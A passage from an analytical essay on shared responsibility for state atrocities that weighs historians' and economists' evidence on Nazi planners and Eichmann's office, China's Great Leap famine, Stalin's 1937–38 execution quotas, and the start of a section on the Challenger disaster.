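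Aly and Heim's best evidence is the large number of planners they identified and the memoranda those planners wrote. Housden (1995), in *Population, Economics and Genocide*, mentions a memorandum by Theodor Schieder, who in October 1939 was working on a scheme for a leftover Polish state. The scheme depended on removing the Jews and farming more intensively. Those who planned the invasion of the Soviet Union expected 20 to 30 million civilians to starve, and according to Reiss they calculated how much ammunition the starvation would save. Noakes accepts that a considerable number of experts made such plans, but he finds no systematic analysis in Aly and Heim's book of how the plans affected the decisions to kill.

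The planners are also an awkward example of the problem of many hands. An expert could pursue a local goal such as raising productivity without wishing to harm anyone, but an expert who lists removing several million people as one way to do it has already proposed a large part of the harm.

### A labour plan from circular to camp

Reiss complains that Aly and Heim have only circumstantial evidence linking the experts' plans to political decisions. In *The Origins of the Final Solution*, Browning does follow one economic plan from its first circular to the people it affected, although the plan was meant to employ Jews rather than to remove them.

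On 5 July 1940 Max Frauendorfer, who ran labour policy in the Generalgouvernement, wrote to all its labour offices. He explained that the territory urgently needed Jewish workers, some of them good craftsmen, because Germany had taken many Polish ones. Until then the Germans had left the payment of forced labourers to the Jewish councils, through which they made Jews administer their own communities, and the councils had run out of money. Frauendorfer now told employers to pay Jews 80 per cent of the Polish wage, to keep up the workers' strength and prevent epidemics. He planned to reserve forced labour in guarded camps mainly for big projects.

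Officials who had grown used to free Jewish labour resisted paying for it. The authorities in Miechow asked permission to go on using unpaid Jews to clean the streets, and the army in Pulawy hired Poles at a higher wage rather than pay Jews anything. In Jaslo the district chief reported that road builders considered Jews too badly fed to be worth the money. His colleague in Czestochowa wrote that he assumed the payment regulation could get lost locally, and that he had acted accordingly.

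Odilo Globocnik, the SS commander in Lublin, did more damage. He wanted 30,000 labourers and 1,000 craftsmen to build fortifications on the border with the Soviet-occupied zone, although Germany's quick victory over France had made them militarily obsolete. On the night of 22 July his men seized 300 Jews in Lublin without telling the labour office, and on 13 August they seized 7,296 across the district. Many of these already had jobs and labour office certificates to prove it. The district's deputy governor protested to Hans Frank, who governed the Generalgouvernement. According to Browning, his letter concerned disrupted projects, infringed jurisdiction and the "undignified position" of the labour officials. By October Globocnik was passing labourers on to the drainage engineers, but his guards had worked them to exhaustion and the engineers had to release them.

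Some 21,000 Jews worked in such camps in 1940. Browning judges that the programme had no military value and little economic value, and that it ruined the workers. Warsaw officials tried again in the spring of 1941 with 15 new drainage camps. One employer announced that his workers owed him 2,000 zloty after deductions for food, shelter, medical care and the guards' salaries. Auerswald, the German commissioner of the Warsaw ghetto, visited several camps and ordered reforms, including extra food for workers in the week before they left for the camps. This food was to come out of the ghetto's existing allocation, so others there would go without it.

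A police captain pointed out that building each of the old camps had cost four and a half times the value of the work done there. Since the spring, 239 Jews had died in the camps. Auerswald opened new camps anyway. At his model camp, most of the workers soon had swollen feet and could not work, and output was no better than before. In June 1942 Frauendorfer warned his district officers to expect the police to start using Jewish labour themselves. The following month Himmler ordered the whole territory cleared of Jews.

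Most of this story can be explained without assuming that anyone wanted the labourers dead. The labour offices wanted workers, Globocnik wanted trenches, the engineers wanted drainage, and every employer wanted someone else to pay. This fits the strict many-hands claim much better than the population memoranda do. It also weakens the idea that thinking about productivity led to murder by itself, since Frauendorfer's concern for productivity gave him a reason to have Jews paid and fed. But he lacked the power to impose this on the SS, or on a district chief who was willing to deliberately mislay a circular.

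### Work or starvation in the ghettos

The German administrators of the Lodz and Warsaw ghettos argued over a similar choice. Some wanted the inmates to work for their food, and others were prepared to let them starve. Their disagreement is evidence against a settled plan. Michman (2024) credits Browning with first challenging, in the mid-1980s, the assumption that the central authorities created the ghettos as a deliberate step towards mass murder. Officials in Lodz did not accept until 18 October 1940 that their ghetto would last and would have to support itself.

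The advocates of work won in both cities, but people in the ghettos kept starving. Browning attributes this to the limits on what the managers could do. Their superiors regarded the ghettos as temporary and gave them low priority. Hitler had explicitly ordered a bare subsistence standard of living for the Poles, and in the Nazi racial hierarchy even the Poles had a better claim to food than the Jews. The managers could therefore use only what nobody else had claimed. Browning concludes that the starvation rations continued "in spite of, not because of, their efforts".

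This may be a fair account of their policy, but it is generous to the men. Auerswald wanted productive workers, but he also knew what starvation was doing to the ghetto and used it as a threat. When too few Jews volunteered for his camps, he told Adam Czerniakow, head of Warsaw's Jewish council, that the ring around the ghetto would tighten until the whole population slowly died out.

Other offices could meet their local goals more easily if the ghetto vanished. The New Republic's *A Tale Of Two Cities*, a review of Gordon Horwitz's book on wartime Lodz, describes how the Germans planned the city as a model of their future, with modern technology and attention to health and culture. That plan required the ghetto and its Jews to disappear. An official could therefore have a professional reason to keep the inmates alive or to want them gone, depending on his office. Nobody had ordered the managers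 to starve the Jews, but superiors had decided who got food first.

### Why the planners cannot explain the choice of victims

Aly soon proposed a different cause. In a second book, published in German in 1995 and in English as *"Final Solution"*, he argued that the pressure came from the resettlement of hundreds of thousands of ethnic Germans, because the Generalgouvernement could not absorb the Poles and Jews whom the regime expelled to make room for them. Mommsen's account of cumulative radicalisation relies on the same bottleneck. The experts barely appear in Aly's second book, where the main figures are Himmler, Heydrich, Eichmann and Frank. Aly explained that the first book had dealt with planners who imagined a blank slate and the second with practitioners. Noakes concludes that it was the practitioners who made the decisions.

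Aly still maintained that murderous ideas rose from below by "a type of capillary action". Noakes calls this a suggestive metaphor but no substitute for showing how the experts' ideas reached the people who made the decisions. The bottleneck theory explains when the regime turned to murder more convincingly than why it did. Noakes calls the crisis self-induced, and the regime responded with murder because of an antisemitic consensus that the shortage of space had not created.

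According to Housden's summary, Dan Diner objected that Aly and Heim took the bureaucratic rationalisations in their documents at face value and missed the antisemitism behind them. Reiss argues more specifically that because the regime had taken away the Jews' businesses and jobs, an expert who described Jews as unproductive was describing the effect of racial policy. He also suggests that the experts may just as well have written their models after the politicians had decided, a possibility Aly and Heim would need to rule out.

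Isabel Heinemann's 2003 study of the SS Race and Settlement Main Office covers another group of professionals, the "race experts" who judged which inhabitants of occupied Poland were fit to become Germans. According to Noakes, she found that they considered their racial criteria perfectly rational and got them accepted over economic ones. Aly and Heim's contrast between sober planners and irrational racists therefore does not hold, because racism could itself be an expert's narrow professional task, with its own forms and examinations.

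Housden used Frank's official diary to test the economic thesis by comparing how Frank treated Poles and Jews. In March 1941 Frank said that four to five million Germans would eventually replace the 12 million Poles in his territory, so the Poles had reason to fear the planners too. In December 1942 a senior official warned him that two million Poles might soon have no official food supply. If the aim was to reduce the population, this was an excellent opportunity. Frank noted that some people did want to exterminate the Poles, but in 1943 he held back 200,000 tonnes of grain to feed them and decided to raise Polish workers' rations from September. That October he called every European a resource for Germany's use. Within a few weeks the SS and police had killed the Jews in the camps at Majdanek, Trawniki and Poniatowa.

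The comparison is imperfect because the police had called the Jewish camps a security threat after a breakout, and because Frank still talked of dealing with the Poles once Germany had won the war. His talk fits Aly's view that the killing was to proceed in stages. Even so, the need for labour protected the Poles but not the Jews. Himmler also treated the two groups differently in the Warthegau, where he dropped the plan to murder Poles who had tuberculosis while the murder of the Jews went ahead.

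In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, the German commissar in the Baltic, asked Rosenberg's ministry whether he should have Jews killed regardless of age, sex and usefulness to the economy. He evidently didn't think the decision was his to make. The ministry replied in December that economic considerations should play no part in the killing. This exchange concerned only one region, but it is strong evidence on the point because a local official raised the economic argument and the centre rejected it.

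Noakes adds that overpopulation in rural Poland cannot explain why the regime used scarce wartime trains to fetch Jews from the furthest corners of Europe. He concludes that Hitler, Himmler and other leaders set the agenda, even though many initiatives came from below. Browning's *Hitler, Antisemitism, and the Final Solution* (2023) likewise places antisemitism and a belief in race struggle at the centre of Hitler's outlook. The planners mainly supplied reasons for a policy whose victims others had chosen, but Noakes thinks they helped to create the climate in which officials could agree on extermination.

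### Arendt and Bauman on officials without hatred

If the leaders acted out of hatred, their subordinates may not have needed to share it. The political theorist Hannah Arendt made the best-known case for this in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her report on Adolf Eichmann's 1961 trial. She wrote that, apart from extraordinary diligence in looking after his own advancement, Eichmann "had no motives at all", and that he would never have murdered a superior to get his job. In her view he "never realized what he was doing", which she called the banality of evil.

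Arendt accepted that Eichmann knew about the deaths, but she came to think that he could not see anything from another person's point of view. Amos Elon explains in his introduction to a later edition that she formed this view gradually as she read the 3,000-page transcript of the police interrogation. The Nazis had also inverted the legal order, so that evil was the civil norm and people had to resist the temptation to be decent. An ambitious man who did not think would find nothing in his surroundings to warn him that he was doing wrong. Critics accused Arendt of exonerating Eichmann, but she supported the death sentence.

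Bauman puts more of the blame on the division of labour, which keeps most participants away from the victim, so their ordinary reluctance to hurt someone does not arise. He also compares the modern state to a gardener who has a design for society and pulls up whatever does not fit. Aly and Heim expressly endorsed this image. Noakes warns that this perspective makes it easy to overlook antisemitism, which had no obvious practical use.

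Arendt's Eichmann and Bauman's distant official would both be well suited to causing harm they had not chosen. A good deal of evidence bears on whether Eichmann and his staff were really like that.

### Inside Eichmann's office

Yaacov Lozowick, in *Malice in Action*, reconstructs the work of Eichmann's department, IVB4, from its letters and from post-war interrogations. It had dozens of staff when most Nazi government departments had five or six. Each group of experts put its own code on the letters it drafted, so Lozowick can tell which group wrote a letter, whoever signed it. In September 1941, for instance, Heydrich signed the decree setting out detailed rules for the yellow star that Jews in Germany had to wear, including where on their clothing to put it. The code shows that the section of Friedrich Suhr, one of Eichmann's subordinates, drafted the decree.

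Lozowick finds initiative in many of these papers. In one of his examples, a letter of December 1942, subordinates informed Himmler that deportations would have to stop for a month because soldiers needed the trains over Christmas. Lozowick reads this as presenting their chief with an accomplished fact, but it is weak evidence of zeal, since they were only reporting a shortage of trains. Hilberg, on whose research Arendt had relied heavily, had better grounds for seeing initiative in Eichmann himself. He thought she had missed the pathways Eichmann found through the German administration for a task without precedent.

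The evidence about what the staff knew is stronger. Eichmann's deputy, Rolf Günther, kept a large chart on his wall that showed where the transports went and how many people were deported to each place. The camps sent back reports of deaths that always gave heart or stomach disease as the cause, and several clerks later said that they had understood what this meant. Elisabeth Marx, an 18-year-old typist, remembered asking two colleagues whether it was really happening. They asked her if she was some kind of idiot. For this office, the typists' recollections are hard to reconcile with Mommsen's remark in the 1990s that he did not think the perpetrators were clear about what they were doing when they killed Jews.

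Knowledge also extended well beyond the SS. In October 1942 representatives of several ministries met in Eichmann's building to discuss the children of mixed marriages. They proposed giving these children an apparently free choice between sterilisation and deportation, and expected most to choose sterilisation. Lozowick infers that the participants knew what deportation meant. They may not have known about the gas chambers, but they plainly thought that any reasonable person would accept sterilisation to avoid deportation.

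Some officials in the office dealt with victims face to face. On 20 October 1942 Günther and Fritz Wöhrn went to the Jewish Community's offices in Berlin to choose employees for deportation, and Günther picked some of them out as they stood in rows. They took 533 people. Wöhrn usually wore civilian clothes to work but put on his uniform to visit Jewish institutions. Survivors remembered him cursing and beating people there. Bauman's account of distance fits the ministry officials at the sterilisation meeting better than it fits Günther and Wöhrn.

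The main source for Eichmann's own beliefs is a set of conversations he had in Argentina in the 1950s with Willem Sassen, a Dutch former SS officer. Bettina Stangneth used the transcripts in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, and Richard Wolin summarizes her findings in *The Banality of Evil*, an article in the Jewish Review of Books. Eichmann told Sassen's circle that he had been a conscientious bureaucrat, but one with "a fanatical warrior" inside him. He regretted nothing, and said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had targeted. Wolin considers Arendt's thesis no longer tenable. Seyla Benhabib replied in 2014 that the case against it does not hold up, and the two continued the argument in several more articles.

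### What testimony and files can prove about motive

Eichmann had reason to present himself in Jerusalem as a small cog. In Buenos Aires he had reason to present himself as important, because he was drinking with fellow Nazis who admired him. Stangneth stresses that he reinvented himself for each new audience. The transcripts she uses therefore make his account in Jerusalem very hard to trust, but they can't simply be taken as the truth either. His conduct during the war is better evidence. In the autumn of 1944, when other Nazi leaders were trying to improve their standing with the Allies, Eichmann defied Himmler's order to stop the deportations from Hungary. A man who cared only about his career had little to gain by that, unless he expected a different superior to protect him.

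The clerks' testimony needs similar care. Sixteen members of the staff admitted to investigators that they had connected their work with the rumours they heard outside. These admissions are fairly credible because claiming ignorance would have been safer. Luise Hering said about 25 years later that handling the lists of the dead had turned her hair completely white. Her account is harder to judge, because she may have been telling the truth but by then had good reason to describe the work as painful.

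Office files can show who drafted an order and often what the drafter must have known, although the section codes on them can mislead. Suhr signed one circular of early 1942 that carries the code of Günther's section, and Lozowick suspects that a secretary made a mistake. Motive is much harder to establish from the files, because an antisemite and a careerist could have dictated the same letter.

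In his 2003 review of Lozowick's *Hitler's Bureaucrats*, George Browder uses Theodor Dannecker, who became Eichmann's representative in Paris, to show how differently the same facts can be read. Lozowick quotes an acquaintance who remembered Dannecker as a fanatical Jew-hater in 1936 or 1937. Browder points out that Dannecker's first serious girlfriend was Jewish, and that their families were close until hers moved away in 1930. Dannecker later joined the SS and worked as a camp guard, but lost that job because of his drinking. Browder thinks his job as a regional "Jewish expert" in 1936 was his last chance of a respectable position.

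Browder therefore distinguishes between officials who had absorbed the ideology and others who "wore" it as part of the job. He thinks the second group could be just as inventive and aggressive as the believers while they held the job. If he is right, initiative does not prove conviction, which weakens one of Lozowick's main arguments. It does not support Arendt's argument either, because an official who takes on hatred to keep his post still knows what he is doing. Browder doubts that even the believers were entirely unaware of what they were doing. He notes that many perpetrators drank heavily and had psychosomatic illnesses, which he takes as signs of a suppressed conscience.

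### Whether the process needed indifferent officials

Eichmann's department is a poor test of the many-hands claim, whatever its members felt, because its local goal and the combined result were the same. Marx said she had gradually learned that its sole task was to push ahead with the "Final Solution". The claim applies better to the people the department dealt with. Otto Stange of the German railways helped coordinate its trains, and the army high command agreed that freight trains bringing Soviet prisoners west should carry Jews on the return journey. For the railwaymen and the army these were transport problems, but they may still have known what the trains were for.

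Inside the department, feelings made little difference to routine work. A typist recalled that Ernst Moes disliked handling the execution of Jewish prisoners in the camps and put it off, while Wöhrn worked quickly and seemed to relish it. According to Lozowick, the orders followed a fixed form and the result was the same. Otto Hunsche once stopped while dictating a letter about the killing of some children, said with great feeling that nobody who had children of his own could do that to someone else's, and then finished the letter. The department did not need officials who felt nothing, and O'Byrne's point that organisations can run on members who do not share their goals seems to hold even here.

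Conviction mattered more when something went wrong. Lozowick writes that a nonentity replaced Dannecker in Paris and did the job so well that nobody could have told from the results that Dannecker had gone. But Browder notices that, in Lozowick's own account, the new man began by cancelling a deportation train because of difficulties, and Eichmann had to stiffen his resolve with threats and trickery. The replacement could do the work without much enthusiasm as long as someone in Berlin wanted the deportations enough to keep pressing him.

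## Competition for promotion: an economic model and evidence from China and the Soviet Union

An unenthusiastic official may still do the work if someone keeps pressing him, as Eichmann pressed Dannecker's successor in Paris. But no leader can press thousands of officials one by one. Economists have argued that he can instead make them compete for his favour. Researchers have since looked for such competition in China's Great Leap Forward and in Stalin's Great Terror. Mao and Stalin both gave orders and backed them with force, so the question in these two cases is how much harm competition added beyond what the orders required.

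### Rewards instead of orders

In *The Bureaucracy of Murder Revisited*, the economists Breton and Wintrobe (1986) explained the zeal of Nazi officials as the result of something like a market. In their model, a superior describes an aim in imprecise terms and lets several offices with overlapping duties work on it. Officials compete for posts, and offices compete for resources, by offering ideas and effort that no rule requires. Breton and Wintrobe call these contributions informal services, which the superior rewards with informal payments such as promotions, bonuses or other favours. In the usual picture of a bureaucracy, by contrast, passive subordinates carry out a superior's precise orders.

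No enforceable contract covers this trade, so an official who devises a new scheme this year has to trust his superior to remember and reward it next year. The model depends on this trust between particular people, which grows as each side keeps its promises and which a change of superior can destroy. The behaviour it describes closely resembles what Kershaw later called working towards the Führer, but it does not require belief in a leader's mission. An official who cares only about his career will act the same way, provided he trusts the person who decides promotions.

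A defendant who pleads superior orders claims that a superior told him to commit the crime and that he had no real choice. If Breton and Wintrobe are right, this defence does not fit how officials competing for promotion worked. An ambitious official brought his chief a scheme that the chief had not thought of and so could not have ordered beforehand. The official could also have kept quiet, though his career would have advanced more slowly. His chief is no less guilty as a result, because he chose what to reward.

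The argument still has to be made separately for each act, because the same official may have volunteered a scheme in March and obeyed a direct command in April. It also depends on what would have happened to him if he had held back. Missing a promotion is a poor excuse for helping to kill people, but the fear of being shot for lagging behind colleagues, which was realistic in the Soviet Union in 1937, is a much better one.

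### Promotions in the SS

Mixon, Sawyer and Treviño (2004), in *The bureaucracy of murder*, looked for this trade in the Third Reich. They report that subordinates devised "solutions" to the Jewish question, and that those who offered the most creative or efficient ones received large rewards. They fairly describe their evidence as "anecdotal/empirical".

We can't tell whether the killing got SS officers promoted by looking only at the careers of men already known for it. The SS grew enormously during the war, so many officers would have risen whatever they did. A proper test would compare inventive officers with similar officers who did only what they were told, and would measure inventiveness without relying on knowledge of who later did well.

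Some well-known careers fit the model badly. Eichmann, its leading example, ended the war as a lieutenant colonel, and Paul Blobel, who led the massacre of Jews at Babi Yar outside Kyiv in 1941, never rose above the middle ranks. The model could still account for Eichmann, who may have lost the trust he had built up when his patron, Heydrich, was assassinated in 1942. But if a promotion can be explained by trust and the lack of one by lost trust, a few biographies cannot disprove the model.

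Competition also served the regime's aims less well than the comparison with a market suggests. For instance, Globocnik's labour round-ups in Lublin disrupted other German projects. Rival officials can gain by wrecking each other's work as well as by improving their own.

### A contest in severity

An invented example, not taken from Breton and Wintrobe, shows how competition can make a policy harsher when nobody has said how harsh it should be. Two officials of equal rank want the same promotion, which is worth 10 to each. Each chooses how severely to carry out the policy, in whole steps. Each step reduces his payoff by 1, for effort and risk, whether or not he wins. Their superior promotes the harsher official, or tosses a coin if they are equally harsh, so in a tie each has an expected prize of 5.

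If both officials have reached the same level of severity, *s*, staying there is worth 5 − *s* to each of them. An official who goes one step further wins the promotion outright, which is worth 10 − (*s* + 1), or 9 − *s*. The extra step therefore gains him 4, however severe the policy has already become. Dropping out of the contest is worth 0, so going one step further is better than dropping out at every tied level below 9.

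| Level at which the two are tied | Value of staying tied | Value of going one step further | Value of dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

At level 8 each official has spent 8 on an expected prize of 5, so both would have been better off if neither had started. Even so, each would rather go to level 9 than give up.

The example does not predict where the contest ends. If one official drops out, the other can win with a single step of severity, which gives the first a reason to come back. Real officials cannot retreat as easily, because they cannot undo a deportation or return grain that people in the cities have eaten. Once an official has taken the earlier steps, dropping out does not recover what he lost by taking them. One more step then still leaves him 4 better off than staying tied, even at level 9 or level 20.

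Suppose instead that the superior ignores severity and decides the promotion by coin toss. Each official expects 5 whatever he does, and each step of severity reduces his payoff by 1, so both choose none, though they are as ambitious as before. The superior doesn't name a level of severity in either version. He decides only whether severity counts, so the first version ranks as a rewarded aim on the scale of central direction. Neither official takes the victims' losses into account in either version.

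The example assumes that the superior can see how severe each official has been. If he sees only their reports, they will compete through what they report. Greiser and Forster did this in part, since each wanted to be first to report that his province was German. Chinese officials did it on a far larger scale.

### Grain and the Great Leap famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise China's farm and factory output quickly. By then the state controlled the production and distribution of food. After the autumn harvest it took grain from the collective farms to feed the cities, to export and to keep in reserve. The peasants lived on what was left, and the government stopped them from moving elsewhere. From 1959 to 1961 famine killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people, most of them in the countryside.

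*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) describes how local officials raced to announce record harvests, which they called "launching satellites". Mao praised these reports because he needed them to silence colleagues who opposed his plan, and the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, celebrated them in hundreds of articles. The reported national harvest was too high by 88 per cent in 1958 and 59 per cent in 1959. Between 1957 and 1959, the state increased the grain it took by 40 per cent, although output fell by 13 per cent. When villages could not deliver enough, officials accused the farmers of hiding grain, ransacked their homes and denied them rations.

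Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to measure how much of this came from provincial leaders' ambitions. They used the division of the Communist Party's Central Committee into full and alternate members. Full members had much greater privileges, status and power, so an alternate who governed a province had a lot to gain from promotion. A full member had a weaker incentive, because the next step was the Politburo, the small group at the top of the party, and few could enter it. If career incentives mattered, alternates should have taken more grain from their provinces than full members did.

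Kung and Chen measured how much grain each province took beyond the normal amount. They reported that this excess procurement ratio was about 3 per cent higher under alternate members of the Central Committee than under full members. They equated the difference with about 1.11 additional deaths per thousand people, and claimed that political rank alone could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate. Even with sound data, this comparison could mislead, because the party did not assign leaders to provinces at random and provinces under alternates may have differed in other ways.

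In 2023 the editors of the American Political Science Review, which had published Kung and Chen's article, issued an expression of concern about it. They warned of possible errors that make its core findings unreliable, including misreported statistical models and wrongly compiled or calculated indicators. Kung and Chen say the original data are unavailable, so rerunning the original analysis cannot settle the matter. Their estimates are therefore claims about the famine rather than established facts.

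*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) returns to the question using regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, on the assumption that they are otherwise much alike. The cut-off was the line between the lowest-ranked full members and the highest-ranked alternates. Near that line, the gap in grain procurement between the two groups was three times the average gap between all alternates and all full members. Career incentives could produce this pattern if the alternates closest to promotion tried hardest. Kung adds that Mao promoted some low-ranked but radical full members shortly before the Leap, perhaps to spur on others who had become complacent.

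This is a better design, but China had only about two dozen provinces, so few of their leaders can have been close to the line. The study is also by one of the original authors, so it is hardly an independent confirmation. The editors cite it and a critical article by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao for discussion of the errors.

### How a fixed quota could starve a productive region

An explanation based on ambition also has to account for where people died. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that provinces that produced more food per person had higher death rates, but only in the famine years. They also calculated that the countryside kept enough of the 1959 harvest to give everyone there about 2,329 calories a day, and estimated that 804 were needed to prevent mass deaths. The food was therefore spread very unevenly among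 rural areas.

Meng and colleagues blame much of this on an inflexible quota. The central government fixed in advance how much grain each region had to deliver, based on the region's expected harvest. Because checking a harvest often took more than a year, officials usually based this expectation on harvests from two or more years before. The government also took a larger share from productive regions, and collectives had to deliver the full amount even if that left them too little to eat.

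Their worked example has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. In a normal year, region A grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. One year in five, the harvest falls by a fifth in both, to 200 tons in A and 136 in B. The government expects an average of 240 tons from A and 163 from B, and wants to leave each of the three places with 134. It therefore takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year. In a bad year, B keeps 107 tons and the city still gets 134, but A keeps only 94 and goes hungry, even though it grew the most food and the country's total harvest of 336 tons exceeds the 300 it needs.

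No one in this example is competing. An official who collects exactly what the plan requires can starve a region if the planners don't learn in time that the harvest failed. Meng and colleagues estimate that the policy explains 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. This is a rough calculation from provincial data, but they found the same geographical pattern in the number of people from each county still alive at the 1990 census, a figure that officials in 1959 could not have falsified.

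Meng and colleagues also tested whether political zeal could explain the pattern instead. Their five main measures of zeal included the growth of steel production, the share of workers who ate in communal dining halls and the size of an earlier political purge. Productive provinces appeared, if anything, less zealous. Famine deaths were also about 25 times as strongly linked to productivity as to the combined measure of zeal. These results are strong evidence against the view that fanatical provincial leaders were the main cause. They are weaker evidence against the career argument, because none of the five measures shows whether a leader hoped for promotion. Meng and colleagues treated Kung and Chen's mechanism as complementary to their own, though they wrote eight years before the expression of concern.

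The harder disagreement is over whether false reports changed the quotas. He and Wu say that the state raised a locality's quota when its officials reported a bigger harvest, which held those officials to their own exaggerations. Meng and colleagues say that quotas depended mainly on older, verified harvests. They even suggest that this was a reason to keep quotas rigid, since officials gain less from lying if it will not change their quota. But by their own figures, the share of the harvest that the state took rose by 24 per cent in 1958 and by another 28 per cent in 1959. Old harvest figures do not obviously explain such a jump, so false reports probably contributed to it. Meng and colleagues accept that false reports could have made the over-procurement worse if the government's later checks failed to correct for them.

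Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, likewise attribute the disaster to a systemic failure of central planning. Officials' lies could also have contributed to the planners' mistakes, because a planner who relies on old or false figures cannot tell that a village has run out of food.

### Fear of a purge

He and Wu study the threat of punishment rather than the hope of promotion, and present their findings as a complement to research on career incentives such as Kung and Chen's. In 1957 the party started the Anti-Rightist Campaign, persecuting nearly half a million people, many of them officials, for criticising its policies. The officials who remained had learned that they could lose their jobs and freedom for expressing doubts about grain policy.

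To test this, He and Wu collected the number of victims in 1,389 counties from local histories. They then used yearly figures from 1954 to 1961 to compare how grain extraction and death rates changed in counties with many victims and counties with few. They counted extraction as excessive if it left less than 165 kilograms of grain per person for the year, the official minimum ration for inactive adults in the cities. A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely to extract too much during the Leap than a county with 55. The same difference in victims raised the predicted death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand.

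Officials in heavily purged counties were also more likely to exaggerate their harvests. He and Wu found no increase in the turnover of county party secretaries, so the purge does not seem to have worked by replacing cautious officials with fanatics. This is consistent with the same officials behaving differently because they were frightened. The arithmetic of the severity contest is the same whether the 10 points are the value of winning a promotion or of avoiding a labour camp.

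The study is still a draft. It is missing about a third of the counties because censors kept many victim counts out of the local histories. Counties with higher grain productivity also had more victims per head, and Meng and colleagues had already linked high productivity to famine deaths through a different mechanism. He and Wu adjust for productivity, but they may not have fully separated the two effects. Even if they have, an increase from 26 to 28 deaths per thousand is a modest part of a famine that roughly doubled the death rate.

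The central government directed some causes of the famine more explicitly than others. It explicitly ordered the grain deliveries, and it rewarded enthusiasm for the Leap without saying how far officials should go. Competition among local officials led to the false harvest figures and probably to much of the violence officials used when searching for grain that did not exist. It also made the famine harder to stop, because the false figures helped Mao defeat the doubters around him.

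But the central leaders had other information and did not act on it. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine at a party meeting in July 1959, they did not take his reports into account in that year's grain procurement. They began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, and ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. Afterwards they blamed local leaders for over-reporting and let peasants punish them. Officials did compete with one another, but the central leaders also had an interest in presenting that rivalry as the whole explanation.

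### Stalin's quotas of 1937 and 1938

Kershaw contrasts Hitler, who kept away from the daily work of government, with Stalin, who constantly interfered in it. The Soviet mass operations of 1937 and 1938 show how specific Stalin's orders could be. According to the Hoover Institution, on 2 July 1937 he told regional chiefs to submit lists of "enemies of the people". The Politburo then ordered Nikolai Ezhov, head of the secret police (NKVD), to begin the round-ups. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Great Terror* lists the targets as repeat criminals, former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich and driven off their land) and others whom the regime considered anti-Soviet.

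Order No. 00447, which followed on 30 July, set quotas for 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences across the country. Panels called troikas, usually with three members, passed the sentences outside the courts. The quotas specified how many people the police should shoot or imprison in each region. Stalin had therefore explicitly ordered mass killing and given the police general authority to choose the victims.

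The order forbade regional police chiefs to exceed their quotas without permission, but allowed them to ask Moscow for higher ones, and many soon did. The police chief in Omsk, in western Siberia, had a quota of 1,000 executions. In mid-August he telegraphed that he had already arrested 5,444 people in the execution category, and asked for the limit to be raised to 8,000. Stalin wrote on the telegram that he was in favour. Historians commonly put the number of people shot under this order at about 387,000, roughly five times the original national quota.

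He and Wu, drawing on the work of the economist Paul Gregory, say that local officials competed to expand their quotas to look loyal, because they feared for their own lives. The officials had good reason to be afraid, since the NKVD was arresting and shooting provincial party secretaries during the same months, and Ezhov's predecessor was executed in 1938.

Historians disagree about whether pressure from the regions also started the operations. J. Arch Getty's *Origins of the Great Purges* (1985) challenged the older view that Stalin planned the whole terror. Getty later argued that regional party secretaries had pressed for the mass operations. A new constitution had given the vote back to former kulaks and priests and promised elections with more than one candidate, and the secretaries feared that these people would organise against them. In Getty's view, Stalin gave in to the secretaries,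 and the quotas were partly an attempt to control local violence.

Oleg Khlevniuk, who wrote the chapter on the party and the NKVD in McLoughlin and McDermott's *Stalin's Terror* (2002), gives Stalin a much larger role. In his account, the centre planned the operations, decided on the targets, approved the increases and ended the killing. Local officials could make the terror worse in their own regions, but they acted within a campaign that Moscow had started and could stop.

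Part of the dispute is about how to read party documents. Getty saw signs of hesitation in Stalin's speeches at the Central Committee meetings that decided the fate of prominent Bolsheviks such as Nikolai Bukharin. *Soviet History During the Great Terror* criticises him for taking such records literally, because historians who do so can end up repeating what the party wanted its audience to believe. A leader may pretend to be undecided about an execution because he wants others to demand it.

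Some evidence points to pressure from below. Gregory, in *Lenin's Brain*, notes that regional party secretaries and NKVD officials had warned Stalin that his enemies were gaining ground. But he also describes Stalin and Ezhov spending about a year preparing to eliminate those enemies "once and for all time". An official who knew that Stalin was looking for enemies had a strong incentive to report some, just as Chinese officials did to report record harvests. The warnings may therefore have been a response to Stalin's suspicions as much as a cause of them.

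Getty's point about the elections explains why a secretary might have wanted mass arrests in his region, but not how the secretaries could have forced Stalin to allow them while he was having so many secretaries arrested. The Omsk telegram also fits Khlevniuk's account better. In it, a police chief asked for seven thousand more executions than Moscow had assigned him, but he needed permission, which Stalin could have refused.

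Competition cannot explain the first 75,950 executions, because Stalin's government had already decided on them. But it helps explain why the number grew so quickly, and why police chiefs asked for higher quotas instead of just filling the ones they had. Regional chiefs could no longer raise their quotas after November 1938, when the leadership in Moscow abolished the troikas and halted the mass operations.

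## Official inquiries: the Challenger launch and two automated benefit systems

Officials in democracies, unlike Stalin's police chiefs, have sometimes caused serious harm that no leader wanted, as in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Official investigators learned much about who knew what in each case, but some of their conclusions are still disputed.

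### How engineers came to accept damaged O-rings

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster rocket, where the seals had failed and let hot gas escape.

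Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint in the steel tube, which was twelve feet across. The second ring was a backup. When the booster ignited, the pressure inside bent the steel and opened the joint slightly. The first ring had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second, but rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold.

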